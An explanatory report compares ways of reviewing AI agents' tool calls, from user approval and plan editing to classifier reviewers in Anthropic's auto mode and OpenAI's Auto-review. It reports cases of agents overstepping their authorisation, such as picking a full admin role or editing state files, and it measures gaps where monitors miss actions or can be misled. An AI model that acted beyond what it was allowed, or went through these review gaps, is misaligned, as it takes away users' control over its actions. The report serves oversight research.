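An auditor may find it hard to tell who wrote a tool call. LangChain marks the messages it creates for *reject* and *respond*, but not a tool's output after an edit, so someone who searches the log for these marks would miss the edits.

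According to its older documentation, VS Code let users review and edit a tool's input parameters before the tool ran. In current Copilot sessions, generic and terminal confirmations are read-only, so users who want different parameters have to skip the call and tell the agent what to change. This takes another round, but the model then writes the new call with the user's correction in its context.

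Neither approach helps if the mistake isn't visible in the call. The command `./tidy.sh` has no arguments to correct, because the folder's name is in a settings file.

### Correcting a plan

Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the Microsoft studies described earlier, asks the user to approve a plan before it does anything (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files.

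1. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
3. The user edits the steps directly, comments in the chat, or asks for a new plan.
4. The Orchestrator updates the plan and shows it again, until the user accepts it.
5. The agents carry out the steps. If the Orchestrator decides that the plan has to change, it asks the user to approve the new one.

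Editing a plan lets users add knowledge that the agent lacks. Suppose a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon. If the user knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it, they can change that step in seconds. A clarifying question would not have helped, because the request was already clear.

The steps are in plain English because most users couldn't check a plan written as a program. But this means the plan can't branch ("if the charger is sold out, then ...") or run two steps at once.

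Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using the system, apparently in the same sessions as the first Microsoft study. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Five found the plans wordy or thought single steps contained too much. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't take up their changes. Four wanted a third option when the agent asked them to approve an action, which is roughly what LangChain's *edit* provides.

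In another test of Magentic-UI, a language model took the user's place on 162 questions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question. Not all of the gain came from better planning, because the simulated user also helped during the task and supplied the final answer in 18% of cases. Few real users would already have a solution plan.

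### Two constraints on a training run

Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) built AgentClick, a similar review page for agents that normally run in a terminal. It shows a plan as a series of cards, one per step. Each card has a type, such as a tool call, a file operation or code execution, so a user can look for the risky types first. The user can rewrite a step, add a constraint to it, move it or delete it.

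In one walkthrough, a user asks Claude Code to plan how to train ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The agent first asks in the terminal which of two programming frameworks to use, and the user has to choose without knowing what the later steps will be.

AgentClick instead shows the whole plan before anything runs. The user adds a constraint to two of the cards (simplified here):

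```
configure the framework
write the training loop    + "Save checkpoint every 10 epochs
                              + best model by val accuracy"
run the training           + "Monitor GPU utilization; ensure
                              >90% utilization for efficiency"
save checkpoints
evaluate the final model
```

An *epoch* is one pass through the training pictures, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the network. With the first constraint, a crash after 95 epochs would lose five epochs of work instead of all 95. The second is meant to keep the graphics processor (GPU), the expensive part of the machine, from sitting idle. Zhuang and colleagues report that the agent then carried out the plan with both constraints.

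The user can easily check the first constraint by looking in the folder for the saved copies. With the second, the user approves a goal without seeing how the agent would reach it. If utilisation is only 70%, the agent might process more pictures at a time, which can change how well the network learns.

Zhuang and colleagues present their three walkthroughs as demonstrations, not as a controlled user study. The walkthroughs show that the features work, but not that users catch more mistakes or save time.

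AgentClick also relies on the agent to follow written instructions to submit its proposals and wait for an answer. This makes it easy to add to an existing agent, but a model that doesn't follow the instructions could act without a review. LangChain's pause is in the software that runs the tools, so the model can't skip it.

### Correcting the history

Sometimes a user only discovers during a run that an earlier instruction was wrong. Four of Magentic-UI's participants wanted to change a completed step and continue from there. AGDebugger, a tool for developers, allows this for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, explain the mechanism:

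1. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent. For the web agent, this includes the address of the page and the position on it.
2. The user selects an earlier message and edits it.
3. AGDebugger restores the agents to their state at that point and starts a new branch of the run.
4. The agents continue from the edited message. The old branch stays available for comparison.

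Eight people each had 30 minutes to correct a failed run. One of the two tasks was to find the 1977 Yankees player with the most walks and report his number of at-bats. The agents had trouble reading the table. One participant changed the instruction so that the web agent would sort the table by walks and then use the top row.

Participants made 24 edits. Fourteen added more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but only two of the eight participants got the agents to the right answer, even though they had a list of the known errors.

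Some edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. The web agent could do only one thing per instruction, so it couldn't follow a reasonable request to visit three websites. Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked, because a model can give different answers to the same text. A developer would have to rerun the branch several times to find out whether one success was luck.

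Both successful participants had edited early messages. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits had less effect because the model still had a long history that conflicted with them. If so, a correction at step 80 may be weakened by what the agent wrote in the first 79 steps.

### Correcting the memory

AgentClick lets users review a compaction summary before the agent saves it. It shows the summary next to the memory entries that changed during the session. Users can edit the summary and choose which entries to load next time.

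For the `tidy.sh` run, the user could add the missing fact:

```
summary   wrote tidy.sh to clear out old .csv files and
          updated the project settings
added     tidy.sh now deletes from "reports"
```

This would give the model the folder's name again. But the user has to notice that something is missing from a summary that reads well, which requires remembering the settings change or looking it up. It is probably more useful for restoring the user's own instructions, such as "leave the reports folder alone", because people are more likely to remember what they asked for.

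Corrections can also affect later drafts. In another walkthrough, the user asked for one email to be rewritten with emoji and a lighter tone. AgentClick stored the preference, and the agent used the same style in its next reply. This saves the user from repeating the request, but the next recipient might prefer a formal reply.

### Asking only about risky actions

Users won't use even good editing tools carefully hundreds of times a day, so many systems sort actions into *risk tiers* and ask only about the higher ones. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that people rubber-stamp approvals when every action needs one, and that an agent with no human review has no limits. As a baseline, it lets read-only operations run without approval and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages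 to outsiders need stricter approval, for example by several people.

Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent asks for approval before actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Users differ in how often they want to be asked. Six of the 12 study participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary.

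The main danger is that a harmful action ends up in a low tier. Text from a web page could cause a model that sorts the actions to mark a dangerous request as safe, so AWS recommends fixed rules as the final authority. But fixed rules cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated. Zed's *Tool permissions* explains how users of that code editor can sort commands by text patterns. In its example, all commands that begin with `npm`, a tool for JavaScript projects, are approved automatically, while `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, requires confirmation. Like the earlier rule for `python`, the `npm` rule allows more than it seems to, because `npm run tidy` runs whatever command the project has stored under the name "tidy".

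Even a correctly sorted action can escape review because of how the software works. LangChain lets developers attach a condition to a tool, so that it asks only about some calls. It checks the condition once when the call arrives and again after the person has answered. Suppose the condition is "ask only outside office hours", which start at nine:

```
08:55   agent proposes a deletion    condition true, so it asks
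09:05   user refuses                 condition now false
        the deletion runs
```

LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

Tiers also need a rule for when nobody answers in time. AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

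### Asking about several actions at once

A *batch* combines several questions into one interruption. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred this to answering questions spread over time. A batch also lets the reviewer see related calls together, such as a command that copies a folder and another that deletes the original.

In LangChain's batch mode, the person's decisions have to arrive in the same order as the calls. If an interface sorts the calls differently on the screen and doesn't restore the order, an approval could go to the wrong one:

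```
calls       1  write_file  report.txt     2  delete_file  data.csv
decisions   1  reject                     2  approve
```

The user wanted to write the report and keep the data, but the opposite happens. LangChain now recommends asking about each call separately, with an identifier that links each question to its answer, and plans to make this the default. But in this mode, if someone sends several answers together and one is invalid, some of the approved calls may run but still appear to be waiting. Answering them again runs them a second time.

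A batch may also encourage people to approve everything in it, although nobody appears to have measured this for tool calls.

### Making actions reversible

If the user can undo an action, the agent doesn't have to wait for approval. The user can review the finished changes together, when their combined effect is clearer. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* describes this for file edits. The agent saves its changes immediately, and the editor highlights them with buttons to keep or undo each one.

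These "pending" changes are already in the files, so a program that the user starts before reviewing them will run with them. Adding the changes to the next saved version of the project also marks them as kept, even if the user hasn't read them.

The list covers only changes made with supported editing tools. A deletion by a script such as `tidy.sh` might not appear, and the user could review every highlighted change without learning of it.

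Some actions can't be undone. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an email, which AGDebugger can't unsend when it resets the agents. Its saved states also don't include changes on a website's servers, so if an agent has ordered a pizza, going back to the menu page doesn't cancel the order. The harness therefore also needs risk tiers that identify irreversible actions, so that users can review them before they run.

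### Are plans better to review than calls?

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people engage more with plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people also judge plans well, using 248 participants recruited online.

Each participant worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. For each task, it wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws.

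Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and counted a participant's trust as *calibrated* if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

| The user could change | Participants | Calibrated trust in the plan | Average plan rating | Correct results |
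|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| The actions | 64 | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 61 | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 60 | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

Involving participants in planning did not improve their calibration. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also score 50%, since half were good. In the single-task results, most participants came close to doing this. Those who could not change anything trusted 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones.

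Editing helped with one flawed plan and harmed the good ones. In a currency exchange task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one. The result was correct for 10% to 13% of participants who could edit the plan and for none of those who couldn't. For the alarm task, which had a good plan, editing reduced correct results from about 92% to 78%. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but one participant wrote that planning was challenging and "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

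A good plan also didn't guarantee a good result. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) went wrong. In about half of those, the agent used a wrong value in an action, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action. The clearest case is the trip to Japan, where the plan had the top rating but only 6% of the results were correct without human involvement, mainly because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When users could correct the actions, 23% of the results were correct.

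A current model would probably make fewer of these errors, so the 33% is out of date. The finding about trust may be less dated. He and colleagues think participants trusted flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of the task, and newer models are presumably at least as good at writing plausible plans. The study's strict format may have made editing harder than necessary, and participants couldn't return to the plan once execution had started.

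Mozannar and colleagues also found that agents often did more within a step than its description included. In the `tidy.sh` example, a step in the plan might read "clear out old .csv files", which is what the user wants, but leave out the settings change that points the script at `reports`.

He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan. For this step, the user would see `./tidy.sh`, which is no more informative than the permission prompt. They also suggest a simulated run before the real one, which would help more. If the simulation listed the files the script would delete, the user could see that the folder was wrong.

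## Can another model do the reviewing?

A user who edits plans and calls still has to read them first. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex let a second model decide instead.

### How auto mode decides

In March, Anthropic described three ways in which Claude Code handles a tool call in auto mode:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own narrow allow-rules.
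2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
3. Everything else goes to the review classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, tools from MCP servers, file operations outside the project, and the starting of sub-agents.

Broad allow-rules, such as the earlier one for `python`, would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. Claude Code therefore ignores them while auto mode is on, but Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is incomplete.

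The classifier first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is "block", it reads the same text again and reasons about it before making a final decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so the review adds little time.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else, including the agent's own comments and all tool results. One of Anthropic's examples is a user who asked an agent to cancel a job on a shared computer system. With invented details, the text might divide like this:

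```
shown     user          "Cancel my job."
shown     tool call     list_jobs
removed   tool result   three jobs, with names and owners
removed   agent         "Job 123 is clearly the one the user means."
shown     tool call     cancel_job   id: 123
```

The classifier should block the last call, because the user never named job 123 and the job might belong to someone else. The agent's confident remark can't affect this decision, because the classifier never receives it. But the classifier also can't check whether the agent took the number from the list or made it up.

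Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's comments and the tool results made it do worse on Anthropic's test of agents exceeding their instructions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The investigation of OpenAI's agents gives another reason to leave out the comments, since the model that read their logs often accepted the agents' explanations.

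By default, the classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Users can change the rules and list the services they trust. The user must also have authorised the action, and serving the user's goal isn't enough. In one case, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the call, according to Anthropic's August post.

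When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 calls to reach twenty mistaken blocks, so a return to manual approval probably means something unusual has happened. The user then has to judge a call from a run they may not have been following.

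### From preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans, so the method now reaches people who don't write software.

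From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Ganglani (2026) reported this wider default on 23 November in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. Users and administrators can choose another mode, but a downloaded project can undo a user's choice. If the project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores both that setting and the default mode in the user's own settings, and uses the built-in default (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Because the built-in default is now auto mode, a user who had chosen manual approval in their settings would get the classifier instead, unless they specify the mode in the command that starts the session.

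### Auto-review in Codex

In April, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second Codex agent answer the first agent's approval requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions that Codex's sandbox allows run without review. The agent must request approval for actions outside the sandbox's limits and for some tools from MCP servers.

The reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it gets relevant tool results and the messages the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, for example by reading a file, but rarely does.

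| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Skips review | read-only tools, edits in the project, narrow allow-rules | actions that the sandbox and other rules allow |
| Tool results | hidden from the reviewer | shown if relevant |
| Agent's messages | hidden from the reviewer | shown, without hidden reasoning |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
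| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user | Codex stops the turn |

OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results, so it could check that job 123 belongs to the user. But it also reads the agent's account of what it is doing, which Anthropic removes from what its own reviewer sees because that account could be misleading.

A user who disagrees with a block can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then receives the approval in its context, but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

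*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the volume of approval requests with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have prompted the user. The reviewer model approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

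### The companies' own error rates

In March, Anthropic published results for three sets of tool calls:

| Calls | Number | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by employees' agents | 10,000 | harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real calls that went too far | 52 | dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

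The second stage removes most of the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The sample also includes only calls that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous calls that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those.

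In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a pull request might do so by overwriting the project's shared history, which the request doesn't cover.

Most of the classifier's blocks may be mistakes even if its error rate is low. Suppose again that 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be wrong. A mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once. But users who look into many blocks and find most of them mistaken may get used to overruling the classifier, much as they got used to approving prompts.

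Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second figure shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts work, but it is weak evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything.

Both companies also found in adversarial tests that people could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving harmful actions.

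### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release and found a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for DevOps work (deploying and running software). Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may change, how far the effects may reach, or how much risk is acceptable.

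The agent took 253 actions that changed something. For each one, Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's decision with a prepared answer about whether the action was within the user's request. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the request (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates.

| | Went too far | Within the request |
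|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits to project files. These included 51 of the 142 actions that went too far, so even a perfect classifier would have missed those 51. Among the actions it checked, the actual classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

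The problem was worst in tasks about cleaning up leftover files and resources, where the miss rate was 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited the file where a program records its current state. This can have the same effect as the command, but Claude Code treats it as a routine edit. Version control helps if the user notices the edit in time, but it may not restore something that another program has already deleted because of the edit.

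These results are consistent with Anthropic's later finding that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to human testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous, and each appeared in a permission prompt, so none was a file edit that skips review. In AmPermBench, the agent may take an ordinary action but misjudge how much of it the user wanted. Anthropic had already found that its classifier was weakest at judging consent. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the choice of tasks.

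Auto mode's catch rate in real use depends on how many harmful actions resemble Anthropic's commands and how many resemble those in AmPermBench. With an even split, it would catch about 54%, but nobody has published the real proportions. The 81% may also be out of date, because Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. For example, the classifier now receives information about whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

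### Assigning review at random

A high catch rate doesn't show that review improves the finished work. A reviewer might stop a bad call and the agent might still fail two steps later, or the reviewer might replace a good call with a worse one. Comparing reviewed calls with unreviewed ones in ordinary use would be misleading, because harnesses send the riskier calls to review.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues avoided this problem in *Knowing When to Intervene* (November 2026) by assigning review at random. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, a virtual coin toss decided whether the call ran directly or went to a reviewer first. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it, or instead send the user a message, such as a question. The agents ran on two smaller models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and did simulated customer service and phone tasks.

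To estimate the effect of reviewing one kind of call, such as cancelling an order, the researchers gave each call a value D:

```
with review      D  =  m1 − m0 + 2·(Y − m1)
without review   D  =  m1 − m0 − 2·(Y − m0)
```

In the customer service tasks, Y is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. A statistical model predicts the chance of success with review (m1) and without it (m0). The factor of 2 is there because the coin toss gave each call a one-half chance of review. If m1 is 0.7 and m0 is 0.6, a reviewed call in a successful task gets 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and one in a failed task gets 0.1 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.3. Single values mean little, but their average estimates how much one review changes the chance of success when later reviews are still random. The average is correct in expectation even if the predictions are poor, because the coin toss doesn't depend on them. Better predictions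 make it more precise.

In GPT-5 nano's customer service tasks, reviewing calls that cancelled orders or changed their items improved success, but the result for payment changes was unclear. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, though reviewing those that read account details helped.

In the phone tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to tools for time and other calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes came up so rarely that its interval included both large benefits and large harm.

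The researchers also tested nine rules for GPT-5 nano in customer service, each sending only one kind of call to the reviewer. All nine had estimated gains over no review.

This suggests that a harness could review only the calls where review has been shown to help. But the phone experiment covers 49 overlapping groups of calls for each agent, and about two or three would probably appear significant by chance even if review did nothing. Sawarni and colleagues recommend new trials of the most promising groups. The experiment also measured task performance rather than harm prevented. The reviewer used much more reasoning than the agents, so it might add less with a stronger agent.

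### Auditing the finished work

A model can also review work after the agent has stopped. Zhao and colleagues describe an automated manager that does this in AgentGUI, the display with the pixel-art office. The manager breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the files, judges each criterion and writes a report. If something is missing, the agent reads the report and resumes.

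The test of the manager used an invented patient record of 98 files, from which an agent had to produce 15 documents. The agents ran on four small versions of Qwen3.5, with 50 runs for each size. The manager was a larger version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Agent's parameters | Completed before the audit | Completed after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
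| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained most, probably because it often tried to save its documents to a location that the sandbox didn't allow. It had already done the work, and the mistake is easy to correct after someone points it out.

The scoring program checked only whether the 15 documents existed, so an agent could complete the task with wrong figures in every one. The manager audited only runs that this program had already found incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manager could have recognised incomplete work by itself, or how often it would have sent good work back. There was also no comparison group in which the agent was simply told to check its work and continue, and that instruction alone might have produced part of the gain. The manager used no more than 1% of all tokens.

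### Who checks the reviewing model?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment apparently got tired, which a classifier doesn't. But the experiment doesn't show that a classifier works equally well at the end of a long run when the danger depends on something that happened much earlier.

The `tidy.sh` example is such a case. In auto mode, the agent's edits to the script and its settings skip the classifier, but the command `./tidy.sh` goes through it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a script by what it does rather than by its name. The classifier also receives both edits, because they are tool calls, so it could work out that the script will empty `reports`. If the settings file had contained `reports` from the start, however, the agent would have learned this from a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive. In Codex, the script could run with no review if the sandbox lets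 it change the folder.

Sub-agents make a sequence of calls even harder to judge. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the task before the sub-agent starts and check the sub-agent's actions after it finishes. If the second check flags a problem, the main agent only receives a warning.

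Someone also has to read the reviewer's decisions to find out how often it is wrong. If the reviewer in OpenAI's illustration wrote 50 words for each of its 720 decisions, reading them all would take about two and a half hours. Reading only the seven refusals would take less than two minutes, but they can reveal only mistaken refusals. Any harmful action that got through is among the 713 approvals or the 9,280 unreviewed actions. In auto mode, most approvals come from the first stage, which outputs only one word, so an auditor has no reasoning to read for them.

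Outsiders can examine Auto-review more easily than auto mode. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and default policy, and Codex keeps the reviewer's transcripts on the user's computer. Anthropic doesn't release auto mode's source or offer it separately, so *Ajar* (2026), which compares safeguards for agents, had to test it inside Claude Code. The researchers told the agent which call to propose, but it didn't always comply, so the classifier never judged some of the calls they wanted to test. They also had to put the instruction in the system prompt, because when they put it in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user appeared to have asked for them.

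A model reviewer works best alongside other protections. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. They can do this without leaving auto mode by writing an *ask rule*, which makes Claude Code show a prompt for every matching call in any mode. A rule for the usual deployment command would let the user check deployments that use it. If the agent deployed through a script with a different name, the rule might not match, and the classifier would decide instead.
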